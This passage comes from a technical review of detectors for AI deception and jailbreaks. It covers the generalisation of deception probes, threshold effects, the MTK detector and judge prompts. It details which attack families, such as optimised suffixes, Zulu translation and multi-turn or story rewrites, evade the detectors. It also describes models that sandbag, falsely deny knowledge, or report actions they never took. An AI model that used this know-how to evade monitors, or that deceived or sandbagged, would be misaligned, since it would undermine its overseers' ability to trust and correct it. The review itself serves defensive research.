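On the 27B model, 0.436 of the 0.498 gain came without any added styles. The remaining 0.062 still cut the share of wrongly ordered pairs from 7.9% to 1.7%, which is good evidence that some of the failures came from narrow training data. The varied data may also have helped indirectly, since Kumar chose the new layer while training the augmented probes.

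Kumar's probes are not the only ones whose performance depends strongly on the layer. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) found that probes for true and false statements work in earlier layers for factual tasks and in later layers for reasoning tasks. A poor result at one layer is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks the information.

Recovery across styles is weak evidence that a probe will transfer to other kinds of deception. The tests on unseen styles used the same pool of questions, the same instructions to be honest or to lie, and the same kind of lie, a false answer to a factual question. A probe could pass by detecting the instruction to lie, and Kumar's probes did score failed lies as highly as successful ones. Kumar did not test the augmented probes on role play or MASK.

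The same limit applies to a result in *Rift* (2026), where a probe trained only on English lies detected lies in Russian, Chinese, Spanish and German with an average AUROC of 1.000. The lie prompts were longer than the honest ones, so the researchers padded the honest prompts to the same length and repeated the test. They regard the language results as their best-controlled evidence of a shared pattern, and report mixed results when they controlled for length across model families. Translation changes the words but not the kind of lie, and it may be an easier test than moving from instructed lies to lies told under pressure.

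### One probe or many

If different kinds of deception need different probes, an operator could keep several and use the one that fits the threat. Natarajan and colleagues tested this idea with the instruction pairs described earlier, in which the same true statement follows either an honest or a deceptive system prompt. They trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B, varying the prompt pair, the set of facts, the tokens and the layer, and split the variance in the probes' scores among these choices. The prompt pair explained 70.6% of the variance, the layer 2.7%, the facts 2.5% and the tokens 0.6%. On a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, the prompt pair explained 71.0%.

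These shares depend on how widely each choice varied. The researchers used dozens of very different prompt pairs but only three layers, and a wider range of layers might have increased the layer's share. They interpret the result as evidence that the probes detect intent, although a probe that detected only the prompt would give the same result. In either case, the wording of two sentences in the training data strongly affects the result.

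They then compared three ways to choose a prompt pair, using ten datasets of deceptive and honest answers. The baseline, a generic pair about honest and deceptive people, had a mean AUROC of 0.689. The best single probe, chosen with 50 examples from each of three of the datasets, reached 0.721. For the third method, they had written prompts for 16 specific kinds of deception, such as bluffing, concealment and white lies. Taking the best of these probes for each dataset gave a mean of 0.797.

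The 0.797 is an upper limit, because the researchers picked the best probe for each dataset after seeing the results on that same data. The best of 16 attempts tends to look good even when none is better than the others. If the baseline and the 16 specific probes were all equally good, the baseline would have a 1 in 17 chance of coming first on each dataset. The chance that it came first on none of the ten datasets would be (16/17)¹⁰, or about 55%, assuming the datasets are independent. So it isn't surprising that the baseline never came first.

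Some gains are too large to be explained by chance. On one part of the MASK benchmark, the baseline scored 0.374 and a probe for dishonesty under pressure scored 0.697. On a sandbagging dataset, where a model underperforms on purpose, a concealment probe raised the score from 0.518 to 0.657. The researchers also split each dataset in half, chose the best probe on one half and tested it on the other. It came first again in 45% of cases, compared with 6.25% expected by chance. This suggests that the matches between probes and datasets are partly real, but finding them this way requires labelled examples of the kind of lie the operator wants to catch.

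A fairer test of matching chooses the probe using only the name of the deception type. The researchers had a language model generate a synthetic dataset for each of the 16 types. The matched probe ranked in the top three on its own dataset in 8 of 16 cases, compared with three expected by chance. It beat the baseline in 12 of 16 cases, and coin tosses would do at least as well about 4% of the time. Naming the type in advance therefore does help, though unevenly.

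According to the paper's abstract, the synthetic results suggest that the ceiling can be reached when the type of deception is known. That seems too strong. The synthetic datasets came from prompts that asked for one named behaviour, which is close to how the probes were trained, and real deception isn't labelled by type. Several of the best matched scores, such as 0.999 for evasion, were also on datasets where many other probes did well. The scores of six probes, including those for evasion, forgery and white lies, were so highly correlated that the probes probably measure much the same thing, so an operator with 16 probes may in effect have considerably fewer distinct ones.

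### Choosing components that carry over

Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, tried instead to make a single probe generalize better. They trained it on role play, using an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, and tested it on three other datasets. In two of these, the model acts as a stock trader who has used inside information. The probe scored 0.874 when the trader was asked to confirm that no inside information was involved, 0.706 when the trader wrote a report on the trade, and 0.606 on the third dataset, which tests sandbagging.

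Yoo and Skapars's method starts with the first 100 principal components of the activations. The first component is the direction along which the training examples vary most, the second is the direction of most remaining variation, and so on. Probes trained on the test datasets themselves, using only these 100 components, scored between 0.869 and 0.950. The components therefore contained the necessary information, but the role-play probe combined them badly.

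They then searched for a better subset of components, starting with none and repeatedly adding the one that most improved the score on the test dataset. The probe's weights still came from role play alone. With about 15 components, the score on trading reports rose from 0.706 to 0.929, and with about 14, the score on sandbagging rose from 0.606 to 0.832. These figures are upper bounds because the researchers used labelled examples from the test datasets to choose the components, although they scored each subset on held-out examples.

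To choose components without such examples, the researchers used a language model. For each component, they gave the model the eight role-play examples with the highest values and the eight with the lowest. The model described the difference and rated from 1 to 10 how useful it would be for detecting deception elsewhere. No component scored above 6, so the researchers kept the 19 that scored 6 in two separate runs. One of these contrasted denial and deflection with specific detail.

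| Test dataset | All activations | Components chosen by the language model | Components chosen with test labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trading report | 0.706 | 0.881 | 0.929 |
| Sandbagging | 0.606 | 0.662 | 0.832 |

The language model's choice closes 78% of the gap on trading reports ((0.881 − 0.706)/(0.929 − 0.706)) but only 25% on sandbagging. The other trading dataset left little room for improvement. The sandbagging score of 0.662 is still too low for most uses. Sandbagging is arguably the more important case for safety testing because it can make a dangerous model look harmless.

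The ratings also missed some useful components. The language model rated one component only 3 because it seemed to contrast talk of illness and leave with talk of projects, but the search had chosen it for both trading reports and sandbagging. Either the rating was wrong or the search picked up a coincidence in small datasets. The role-play data has only 59 honest examples, and the trading reports only 61 deceptive ones. Yoo and Skapars tested one model and one training dataset, so the approach is promising but far from established.

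### Many kinds of deception, or the wrong features of one

Poor transfer may mean that deception is many different things inside a language model, each of which needs its own detector. Alternatively, deception may have a common core that probes fail to learn because the training data contain easier cues. Natarajan and colleagues favour the first explanation. The component search supports the second, because weights learned from role play alone could detect other deception once the distracting components were removed.

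Kumar rejects a single direction for deception because a probe using only the first principal component scores 0.61 to 0.80, while one using five scores at least 0.91. This argument doesn't work, because a linear probe on five components, or on 50, still combines them into one weighted sum, which is a single direction. The result shows only that the probe's direction differs from the one along which the activations vary most. The failures to transfer are much better evidence against a universal direction.

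But a direction that works for every dataset can exist even when training on one dataset does not find it, as Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) demonstrated in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*. Probes trained on any one of five kinds of true and false statements (definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics) worked well on the other four. They failed, with an AUROC of about 0.55, on sycophantic lies, in which a model changes its answer to agree with a user who claims expertise. Yet a single probe trained on all the datasets together did about as well on each of them as the best separate probe.

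This is weaker support for a common core than it may seem, because the joint probe was trained on examples of every kind of lie it was tested on, and so could have added together several narrow features. Ying and colleagues raise this possibility after finding that the general direction was of little use for changing the model's behaviour. Pushing the activations along most of the narrow directions made the model slightly better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones, while pushing them along the general direction made it slightly worse. They conclude that directions of different generality coexist.

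They also have a measure of similarity between probes that predicts transfer very well. Let **w**₁ be the weights of a probe trained on one dataset, **w**₂ the weights of a probe trained on the test dataset, and Σ the covariance matrix of the test activations. The measure is

*ρ* = **w**₁ᵀΣ**w**₂ / √(**w**₁ᵀΣ**w**₁ × **w**₂ᵀΣ**w**₂).

*ρ* accounts for 98% of the variance in transfer scores, compared with 56% for the ordinary angle between the two probes' weights. This is less surprising given that *ρ* is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. The second probe is nearly perfect on that data, so any probe that agrees with it must also do well. Operators can use *ρ* to explain a failure afterwards, but not to predict one on an unfamiliar kind of lie, because finding the second probe's weights, **w**₂, requires labelled examples of that kind.

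The practical test of a broadly trained detector is how it does on a kind of lie missing from its training. In *The Geometry of Lies*, Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026) studied an especially difficult kind, in which a model says it doesn't know the answer to a dangerous question although it has shown that it does. On a 70-billion-parameter Llama, a published probe trained on instruction pairs scored 0.12 on these false denials. A probe trained on all the other datasets together did well on most kinds of lie missing from its training. Its mean AUROC was about 0.92, but that average excludes the false denials.

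Al Zami and colleagues tried to do better without labelled lies. They had the model play deceptive and honest characters, and used the difference in its average activations between the two as a direction. Adding characters who falsely deny knowledge improved the ranking, but mainly because the direction responded to the wording of denials. Of the 139 lies in the Llama data, 125 are denials, so checking whether a reply denies knowledge gives an AUROC of 0.916.

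The researchers removed this cue by comparing only replies that read exactly "I do not know the answer." On Llama, 78 of these replies were false and 112 were honest. At the middle layer, the directions from role play separated the false replies from the honest ones no better than random directions. A different direction, built by contrasting questions the model could answer with questions nobody could answer, separated them on two of the four models tested and narrowly on a third.

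False denials give some support to both readings. The first attempts relied on wording, which was the wrong feature, and the most successful attempt needed information specific to this kind of lie. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) also found that the types of lie in the training data substantially change what a probe can detect, while more complex probes helped only in some cases. Training on many kinds of lie is sensible under either reading, but it gives no assurance that a probe will detect a kind nobody thought to include.

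### Shifts in a deployed system

The study by Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind concerns requests for help with cyberattacks, not deception, but it shows which changes caused trouble for probes meant for a real product. They trained most of their probes on about 3,200 prompts, nearly all of them short, and tested them on prompts of up to a million tokens, conversations with several turns, and disguised attacks. They set the thresholds on separate data and counted a false alarm on ordinary traffic as ten times as bad as a missed attack. All figures are percentages:

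| Detector | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Multi-turn attacks missed | Known jailbreaks missed | Attacks rewritten as stories missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over tokens | 13.7 | 99.1 | 63.3 | 70.5 | 47.6 | 0.5 |
| Attention probe | 10.0 | 87.9 | 35.9 | 2.4 | 43.4 | 0.0 |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 9.4 | 1.3 | 29.3 | 3.3 | 35.5 | 1.2 |
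| Attention probe, highest ten-token window | 8.6 | 3.0 | 26.3 | 2.4 | 42.5 | 1.2 |
| Sum of highest token scores (20 heads) | 9.5 | 0.0 | 20.9 | 7.6 | 38.5 | 82.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with a prompt | 8.6 | 6.1 | 13.5 | 8.7 | 20.7 | 0.7 |

The linear probe fails on long prompts because averaging over tokens dilutes the harmful request. A 100-token request makes up only about 0.01% of a 900,000-token prompt. The attention probe learns a weight for each token, but these weights do too little to counter the dilution. Taking the highest token scores instead of averaging catches every long attack but also flags 82.1% of long harmless prompts. The researchers selected a design that averages over windows of ten tokens and takes the highest window, so that one odd token matters less.

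Training on long prompts worked about as well, but it cost 22 times as much as training on short ones. Unlike in most of the deception studies, a better design could replace more data here, because the developers knew exactly what would change and why it caused misses. They had no similar fix for attacks spread over several turns or rewritten as stories. No detector was best on every test. The prompted language model missed fewer of both kinds of attack than the selected probe, but it flagged 14.1% of innocent cybersecurity questions, and the probe flagged 6.7%.

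Google used these findings when it added probes to Gemini. The study relied on curated or synthetic attacks, so its miss rates do not measure how many real attacks the deployed probes would miss.

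## How the decision threshold changes the result

Most studies of deception probes report AUROC, but an operator has to choose a threshold. It usually has to be strict, because most products receive far more harmless prompts than attacks. At a strict threshold, a detector with an excellent AUROC can miss nearly every attack. It can also raise several times as many false alarms as the operator intended if the harmless prompts differ from those used to set the threshold.

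### High AUROC with low detection

A simple model shows how much a detector's results can vary at the same AUROC. Suppose that the scores of harmless prompts are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and those of attacks with mean *m* and standard deviation *s*. Medical researchers use the same model for diagnostic tests, and *Comparison of Semiparametric, Parametric, and Nonparametric ROC Analysis for Continuous Diagnostic Tests* gives its general form.

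The difference between a random attack score and a random harmless score is also normal, with mean *m* and variance 1 + *s*². AUROC is the probability that this difference is positive:

AUROC = Φ(*m*/√(1 + *s*²)),

where Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below *x*. *Parsimonious estimation of signal detection models from confidence ratings* uses this formula to compare how well different observers detect a signal.

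Now let *z* be the (1 − α) quantile of the harmless scores, which is the score that only a share α of harmless prompts exceeds. It is 1.64 for an FPR of 5%, 2.33 for 1% and 3.09 for 0.1%. With the threshold at *z*, the share of attacks that score above it is

detection rate = Φ((*m* − *z*)/*s*).

The two formulas combine *m* and *s* differently, so detectors with the same AUROC can have very different detection rates. In every row of this table, AUROC is 0.95:

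| *s* | *m* | Detection at 5% FPR | At 1% FPR | At 0.1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.72 | 60% | 2% | below 0.001% |
| 1 | 2.33 | 75% | 50% | 22% |
| 2 | 3.68 | 85% | 75% | 62% |

When *s* is 0.3, nearly all the attack scores lie in a narrow band around 1.72. The threshold for 5% FPR is just below the middle of this band, and the threshold for 1% FPR is above almost all of it. AUROC barely reflects the effect of changing the threshold, because it compares attacks with all harmless prompts, and only a few of those have scores near either threshold.

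Some of this holds without normal distributions. Suppose a detector catches a share *t* of attacks at an FPR of α. At any stricter threshold it catches at most *t*, and at any looser one it catches at most everything, so the area under its curve is at most α*t* + (1 − α). Therefore

*t* ≥ 1 − (1 − AUROC)/α.

An AUROC of 0.95 guarantees a detection rate of at least 50% at 10% FPR, but guarantees nothing at 5% or below. Guaranteeing any detection at 1% FPR requires an AUROC above 0.99. In the worst case at FPRs below 5%, every attack gets the same score and 5% of harmless prompts score higher. The detector then catches no attacks when the FPR is below 5% and all of them when it is above.

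### Thresholds set on different harmless prompts

Tehabsim and colleagues tested how real detectors behave at strict thresholds. They used twelve published jailbreak families and four open chat models from 2023 and 2024 (Llama-2, Llama-3, Mistral and Vicuna), each with seven or eight billion parameters. The attackers did not adapt to the detectors.

Four of the detectors use the language model's internals. One is a linear probe. HiddenDetect measures how closely a prompt's activations match a direction associated with refusals. GradSafe compares a prompt's gradients, which describe how training on the prompt would change the model's weights, with those of known safe and unsafe prompts. MTK flags a prompt if its activations take an unusual path through the model's layers. A fifth, windowed perplexity, is a baseline that measures only how improbable the text is.

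*Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) introduced a detection method called MTK. The paper reports that, on Llama-2, MTK detected 95% of attacks with a false positive rate of 5% on ordinary prompts and 2% on harmless prompts with alarming words, such as a question about how to make a bomb-shaped cake.

Tehabsim and colleagues set each threshold in the usual way, with a quantile rule. For a set *C* of harmless prompts and a target rate α, the threshold is

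*τ* = the (1 − α) quantile of {score(*x*) : *x* ∈ *C*}.

They first applied the rule to 200 prompts from Dolly, the set of ordinary instructions that Fomin also used. On other Dolly prompts, MTK's FPR on Llama-2 stayed close to 5%. They then applied the same thresholds to harmless prompts from ToxicChat, a collection of messages that real users sent to a chatbot. These are the realised FPRs, in percent, for a target of 5%:

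| Detector | Llama-2 | Llama-3 | Mistral | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 23.6 | 11.6 | 27.2 | 25.2 |
| Linear probe | 19.8 | 12.4 | 16.6 | 16.4 |
| GradSafe | 7.8 | 11.0 | 30.4 | 26.0 |
| HiddenDetect | 7.8 | 6.8 | 2.6 | 9.8 |
| Windowed perplexity | 16.2 | 12.2 | 13.8 | 17.4 |

MTK flagged 2.3 to 5.4 times as many harmless prompts as intended. On WildChat, another collection of real conversations, 19 of the 20 combinations exceeded the target. These results do not show that MTK's published rates were wrong, because its developers also used ToxicChat in their main evaluation and their released code omits the step that sets the threshold.

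Chance explains little of the excess. A threshold based on only 200 prompts is imprecise, but Tehabsim and colleagues calculate that it should rarely give a realised FPR above about 9% if the new prompts are like those 200. Sixteen of the 20 figures in the table are higher. When they set MTK's threshold on equally small samples from ToxicChat, it flagged fewer harmless prompts than the Dolly threshold did. Disguised attacks in the real traffic don't seem to explain it either, since removing WildChat prompts with obvious signs of a jailbreak changed little.

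The more likely reason is that Dolly prompts get lower scores than real messages, which makes the threshold too low. For MTK and the linear probe, the harmless examples used to build the detector also include some Dolly prompts, so it isn't surprising that other Dolly prompts get especially low scores. Thresholds transferred better between ToxicChat and WildChat, though still imperfectly.

Under the normal model, if harmless scores rise by half a standard deviation and the threshold stays the same, an intended FPR of 5% becomes 12.6%, 1% becomes 3.4%, and 0.1% becomes 0.48%. The relative error is larger for stricter targets. MTK's 23.6% on Llama-2 corresponds to a shift of about 0.93 standard deviations.

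Other kinds of detectors have the same problem. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026) describes a probe that detects whether a language model is complying with a request. For each of the 380 ordered pairs of 20 domains, the researchers trained the probe and set its threshold on the first domain, then applied it to the second. AUROC was nearly as high across domains as within them. Thresholds set for a 5% false positive rate (FPR) gave a median FPR of 7% on the second domain, but in the worst one-twentieth of pairs the FPR was at least 26% to 31%, depending on the set of pairs. An operator who tried the threshold on one or two new domains would probably see nothing wrong.

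*SpecGuard* (2026) describes a similar pattern in a detector of backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a model misbehave. The detector looks for an unusually low acceptance rate, which is the share of proposed next tokens that the model accepts. On clean inputs, the average rate was about 0.83 for maths problems but 0.68 for summaries of news articles, because a summary can continue in many more reasonable ways. A threshold that suits maths problems could therefore flag many clean summaries. Yet the average rate for triggered inputs was far below the clean rates in all four domains tested, so the detector still had a usable signal. The paper recommends setting the threshold again on representative traffic instead of training a new detector.

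A stricter threshold can remove most of a detector's true detections and still not prevent false alarms on new inputs. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026) tested a guardrail for AI agents that relies on text similarity. The researchers chose a stricter threshold that flagged none of 192 legitimate replies from either of two models. On new request templates and source formats, it flagged 15 of 192 legitimate replies from the first model (7.8%) and 69 of 192 from the second (35.9%). For the first model, the stricter threshold also cut detection from 11 of 19 true cases to one. Both the templates and the formats had changed, so the test can't show which change caused the false alarms.

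An operator can instead choose a threshold to aim for a particular detection rate, but that rate may not carry over either. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) reports that a detector with an AUROC of 0.936 caught 68.2% of attacks in the test, though its threshold was chosen to catch 80%.

Published detection rates "at 1% FPR" often use a threshold chosen on the same harmless prompts used to measure the FPR, which is therefore 1% by construction. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) does this and acknowledges that it favours the detectors, since an operator has to choose the threshold in advance. The best threshold can differ widely between datasets. For Fomin's probe, the threshold with the highest F1, chosen with hindsight, was 0.01 on two of the held-out datasets and 0.73 on another.

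### Attack families missed after resetting the threshold

To reduce MTK's false alarms, Tehabsim and colleagues set its threshold using about 1,000 real messages from ToxicChat. The realised FPR on other ToxicChat prompts fell to between 3.2% and 5.4%. Average detection across the twelve attack families also fell, from 96.5% to 57.0% on Llama-2 and from 93.3% to 74.2% on Llama-3. Much of the earlier detection had depended on flagging far more harmless prompts than intended.

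The losses were very uneven. This table shows AUROC and then the detection rate for MTK on some of the families, with the new threshold:

| Attack family | Llama-2 | Llama-3 | Mistral | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAA (template plus an optimised suffix) | 0.942, 11.4% | 0.918, 0.2% | 0.981, 100% | 0.850, 2.6% |
| Zulu (request translated into Zulu) | 0.902, 3.4% | 0.975, 75.2% | 0.958, 68.8% | 0.866, 10.8% |
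| AutoDAN (automatically evolved templates) | 0.969, 93.6% | 0.984, 95.6% | 0.925, 10.8% | 0.961, 74.4% |
| DrAttack (request split into parts) | 0.922, 58.4% | 0.960, 86.2% | 0.928, 12.4% | 0.957, 78.8% |
| PAIR (wording refined by another AI) | 0.936, 76.8% | 0.956, 82.8% | 0.977, 90.6% | 0.939, 72.6% |

On Llama-2, MTK's AUROC is slightly higher for SAA than for PAIR, but it detects only 11.4% of SAA prompts, compared with 76.8% of PAIR prompts. On Llama-3, it detects only 0.2% of SAA prompts, although its AUROC is 0.918. For that AUROC, the normal model with equal spreads (*s* = 1) would predict a detection rate of 63% at 5% FPR.

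The SAA scores on Llama-2 are close to the worst case described earlier, in which all attacks get the same score. With an AUROC of 0.942, detection in that case would jump from zero to 100% at an FPR of 1 − 0.942, or 5.8%. In the data, detection rises from 11.4% to 100% as the realised FPR goes from 5.4% to 7.6%. A slightly different sample of harmless prompts could therefore have changed the detection rate from 11.4% to 100%. A single detection rate for such an attack family is of little use without the rates at nearby FPRs.

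MTK also misses most SAA attacks when the prompts go beyond the single request used in the released set. On the researchers' version with 850 requests, it caught 11.2% on Llama-2, 0.7% on Llama-3 and 1.8% on Vicuna. Removing the suffix raised detection to 93.5% on Llama-2 and 96.9% on Llama-3, so on those models the suffix hides the attack from the detector. On Vicuna, removing it raised detection only to 6.7%.

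At a target of 5%, 11 of the 16 combinations of an internal detector and a model had an AUROC of at least 0.85 but a detection rate below 20% on at least one attack family. This count excludes families with fewer than 50 prompts. Nine of the 11 combinations still had such a family when SAA was also excluded, mostly because of the Zulu attack.

At a target of 1%, no internal detector caught more than 41.6% of attacks on average. This table gives the results for three of the five detectors on the Llama models, averaged over the twelve families:

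| Model | Detector | AUROC | Detection, 5% target | Detection, 1% target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | MTK | 0.935 | 57.0% | 12.5% |
| Llama-2 | Linear probe | 0.950 | 70.5% | 36.3% |
| Llama-2 | Windowed perplexity | 0.574 | 25.2% | 17.1% |
| Llama-3 | MTK | 0.962 | 74.2% | 17.4% |
| Llama-3 | Linear probe | 0.938 | 68.3% | 41.6% |
| Llama-3 | Windowed perplexity | 0.595 | 23.3% | 16.0% |

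On Llama-3, MTK outperforms the linear probe on AUROC and at a 5% false positive rate, but at 1% the probe catches more than twice as many attacks. An operator who needs the stricter threshold would pick the worse detector by relying on AUROC.

Windowed perplexity has an AUROC little better than chance, yet on Llama-2 at 1% it catches more attacks than MTK does. It catches every SAA prompt, because the suffixes are so improbable as text, but it catches few of the fluent attacks. Its AUROC is low mostly because it would miss some attack families at any sensible threshold. It could still be valuable combined with other detectors, and Tehabsim and colleagues recommend it as a complement to the internal detectors.

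A low detection rate can have different causes, and a lower threshold fixes only some of them. HiddenDetect's AUROC for SAA on Llama-3 is 0.090, which means it usually scores these attacks below harmless prompts, so no reasonable threshold would help. On Llama-2, MTK separates SAA attacks from harmless prompts well, but the attacks score just below the threshold. An operator could lower the threshold to catch them if a 7.6% FPR is acceptable.

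The models are older and fairly small, and some families have few prompts (one has only 19), so the exact rates may not carry over to newer systems. The researchers also adapted HiddenDetect, and adapted GradSafe on three of the models, so the comparison between detectors is less reliable than the comparison between thresholds.

### Changing the reference prompts

The threshold depends on one set of prompts, and the scores can depend on another. MTK compares each new prompt with a reference bank of 800 harmless and 800 malicious prompts. At every layer of the language model, it finds the *k* harmless reference prompts whose activations are closest to those of the new prompt. For the *j*-th closest, it counts the malicious reference prompts that are closer still. Call this count *c*ⱼ. Among all the reference prompts, the *j*-th harmless one then has rank *j* + *c*ⱼ, so the average rank is

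*r* = (*k* + 1)/2 + (*c*₁ + … + *c*ₖ)/*k*.

With *k* = 3 and counts of 0, 1 and 3, the ranks are 1, 3 and 6, and their average is 3.33. A high average means many malicious prompts are nearby. MTK records this average at each layer and uses an outlier detector, trained only on harmless prompts, to decide whether the sequence is unusual.

An unusual sequence is not necessarily malicious. Tehabsim and colleagues found that on three of the four models, SAA prompts had fewer malicious prompts near them than harmless prompts did. The exception was Mistral, where MTK detected SAA.

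Even that success depended on which prompts were in the bank. When the researchers drew new banks for Mistral and kept the test prompts and the outlier detector's random settings fixed, detection of SAA ranged from 0% to 100%. They also ran the released code with 50 random seeds, which change the bank along with other parts of the test. The released seed had the highest mean AUROC on three models and the second highest on the fourth. The researchers do not infer why the developers chose those seeds, but a typical seed would have given less favourable results. On Mistral, the median detection rate for SAA was 30.3%, compared with 100% at the released seed.

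To test cause and effect, they replaced 200 malicious prompts in the bank with prompts built like SAA attacks, none of which appeared in the test. They then refitted the outlier detector and reset the threshold for 5% FPR. As a control, they replaced the same 200 prompts with ordinary malicious ones from the original source. Each cell gives the detection rate for SAA and then the mean for the other eleven families, averaged over three banks:

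| Change to the bank | Llama-2 | Llama-3 | Mistral | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.0%, 61.0% | 0.2%, 78.5% | 43.8%, 47.2% | 1.1%, 56.3% |
| Ordinary malicious prompts | 0.0%, 55.5% | 0.2%, 78.9% | 35.7%, 41.7% | 0.9%, 55.9% |
| SAA-like prompts | 70.6%, 56.4% | 100%, 72.7% | 32.4%, 9.5% | 100%, 49.2% |

On Llama-3 and Vicuna, the SAA-like prompts raised detection of SAA from about 1% or less to 100%, but detection of the other families was about six or seven points lower than in the control. On Llama-2, detection of SAA rose by about 70 points, and detection of the other families was no worse than in the control. On Mistral, detection of SAA fell slightly, and mean detection of the other families fell from 41.7% to 9.5%.

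Improving coverage of one family can reduce coverage of others because all families share the reference bank and the threshold. Adding SAA-like prompts changes the average ranks of every prompt, including the harmless prompts that determine the threshold. The overall average can hide the drop in other families. On Llama-3, adding the SAA-like prompts raises mean detection over all twelve families from 72% to 75%, although mean detection over the other eleven falls.

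An operator who updated a detector for a new attack and tested it only on that attack would have seen a perfect repair on Llama-3 and Vicuna. The operator would also need to rerun the old attacks at the new threshold to notice that the detector had become worse at catching them.

### Deceptive reports by AI agents

Strict thresholds cause similar problems in detecting deception. In *AgentDecept*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents everyday tasks in simulated email, shopping and payment apps, under pressures such as a broken tool or a notice from an authority. A language model then checked each agent's report to the user against the record of the agent's actions. In one case, an agent ran out of search quota and deleted no emails, but reported that it had deleted a set of them.

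The researchers trained probes for three kinds of misleading report: falsification (an explicit false claim), concealment and equivocation. They ran the transcripts through a separate open model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and used its activations. A transcript's score is the highest score of any token that the agent wrote. On real transcripts from Gemini models, the results were:

| Probe | AUROC | Detection at 1% FPR | At 2% FPR | At 5% FPR |
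|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falsification | 0.979 | 18.9% | 56.8% | 100% |
| All three combined | 0.943 | 17.9% | 35.9% | 74.4% |

The falsification test contains 37 deceptive transcripts, so these percentages correspond to 7, 21 and 37 of them. Raising the FPR from 1% to 2% triples the number caught. The exact rates are uncertain with so few cases, but they clearly depend on the threshold.

The combined detector flags a transcript if any of the three probes passes its threshold. At a 2% false positive rate, it catches only 14 of 39 cases, fewer than the falsification probe alone. This is probably because the three probes share one allowance of false positives, so each needs a stricter threshold. Nearly all the deceptive transcripts in this test are falsifications, so the other two probes add few detections to make up for this.

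The FPR is measured per neutral turn, while detection is measured per transcript. An agent takes many turns, so the share of honest transcripts with at least one false alarm could be considerably higher than 1% or 2%. The probes also read the activations of a different model from the Gemini model that wrote the transcripts. Good results would therefore show that the transcripts contain recognisable signs of falsification, but would not show anything about the Gemini model's internal state.

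### The wording of a judge's prompt

For a judge model that returns only a verdict, the wording of the prompt can do the work of a threshold by making the judge more or less ready to answer UNSAFE. Fomin tested four prompts for the same judge, Llama-3.1-8B, on about 10,000 indirect injections and harmless prompts. The last column is a calculation from his figures:

| Detector | Injections detected | FPR | Implied separation |
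|---|---|---|---|
| Judge, plain instruction | 11.0% | 1.4% | 0.97 |
| Judge, prompt names indirect injection | 23.5% | 0.5% | 1.85 |
| Judge, prompt with three examples | 46.0% | 3.5% | 1.71 |
| Judge in the role of a security analyst | 93.0% | 18.9% | 2.36 |
| Activation probe, threshold 0.5 | 68.2% | 3.4% | 2.30 |

With the same judge model, an evaluator who tried only the first prompt would conclude that it misses nearly everything, while one who tried only the fourth would conclude that it flags far too much.

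The normal model helps to separate a change of threshold from a change in the detector's ability to tell attacks from harmless prompts. With *s* = 1, the formula for the detection rate can be rearranged as *m* = *z* + Φ⁻¹(detection rate), where *m* is the distance between the average attack and the average harmless prompt. If the wording changed only the threshold, *m* would be the same for every prompt. It is nearly the same for the second and third prompts, at 1.85 and 1.71. But the plain instruction catches fewer attacks than the second prompt and also causes more false alarms, so the wording changes more than the threshold.

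By this measure, the security-analyst prompt separates the two groups about as well as the activation probe does. But the calculation assumes normally distributed scores with equal spreads, and the judge's harmless cases are clearly more mixed than that. With the same prompt, the judge flagged 40.6% of ordinary instructions from one dataset and 91.1% of harmless emails from another, and Fomin considers it unusable. He also points out that an operator can move the probe's threshold by any amount, whereas each judge prompt gives one fixed pair of detection and false-alarm rates. Asking the judge to reason before answering did not help, because this small model never reached a readable verdict on the attacks.

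Rewording a judge's prompt can change the results substantially, even when no change is intended. Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, wrote 12 prompts with the same definition of harm and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 judge the same responses with each. It called between 13.3% and 37.5% of DeepSeek V3's responses harmful, depending on the prompt. Most of the variation came from small differences in phrasing, such as "seasoned content safety specialist" instead of "senior AI safety evaluator", rather than from the planned differences in structure or role. The rate varied by 39.6 percentage points for copyright requests but not at all for harassment, where the judge found no harmful responses with any prompt.

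Zhang had no human labels for the responses, so the extra flags could be correct detections, false alarms or a mixture. The study shows that the judge became stricter, but not how strict it should be. Comparisons between the tested models varied less across prompts than the rates themselves. DeepSeek ranked as the least safe of the six models with every prompt, but several models in the middle changed places.

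A judge can also disagree with itself by chance when the same request is repeated. *JudgeSense* (2026) accounts for this by comparing how often each judge agrees with itself on reworded requests and on repeated ones. Across 25 judges, agreement was still lower on reworded requests in all four tasks tested.

An operator can use this sensitivity deliberately by changing the policy in the prompt. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026), replacing a strict policy with a lenient one changed 32% to 71% of verdicts, depending on the judge. At least 99% of those changes were from unsafe to safe, as expected from a higher threshold. But the judges also changed about 6% to 9% of their verdicts when the researchers moved the policy's exceptions elsewhere in the text without changing its meaning. An operator who edits a judge's prompt for clarity may therefore also change its detection rate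 and FPR.

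## What a detector's confidence means after a shift

Many detectors return a score between 0 and 1 that looks like a probability. An operator may take a score of 0.01 to mean a 1% chance of an attack and let the prompt through without another check. That is reasonable only if about 1% of the prompts with this score are attacks, which may stop being true when the attacks or the harmless prompts change.

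### Calibration and threshold setting

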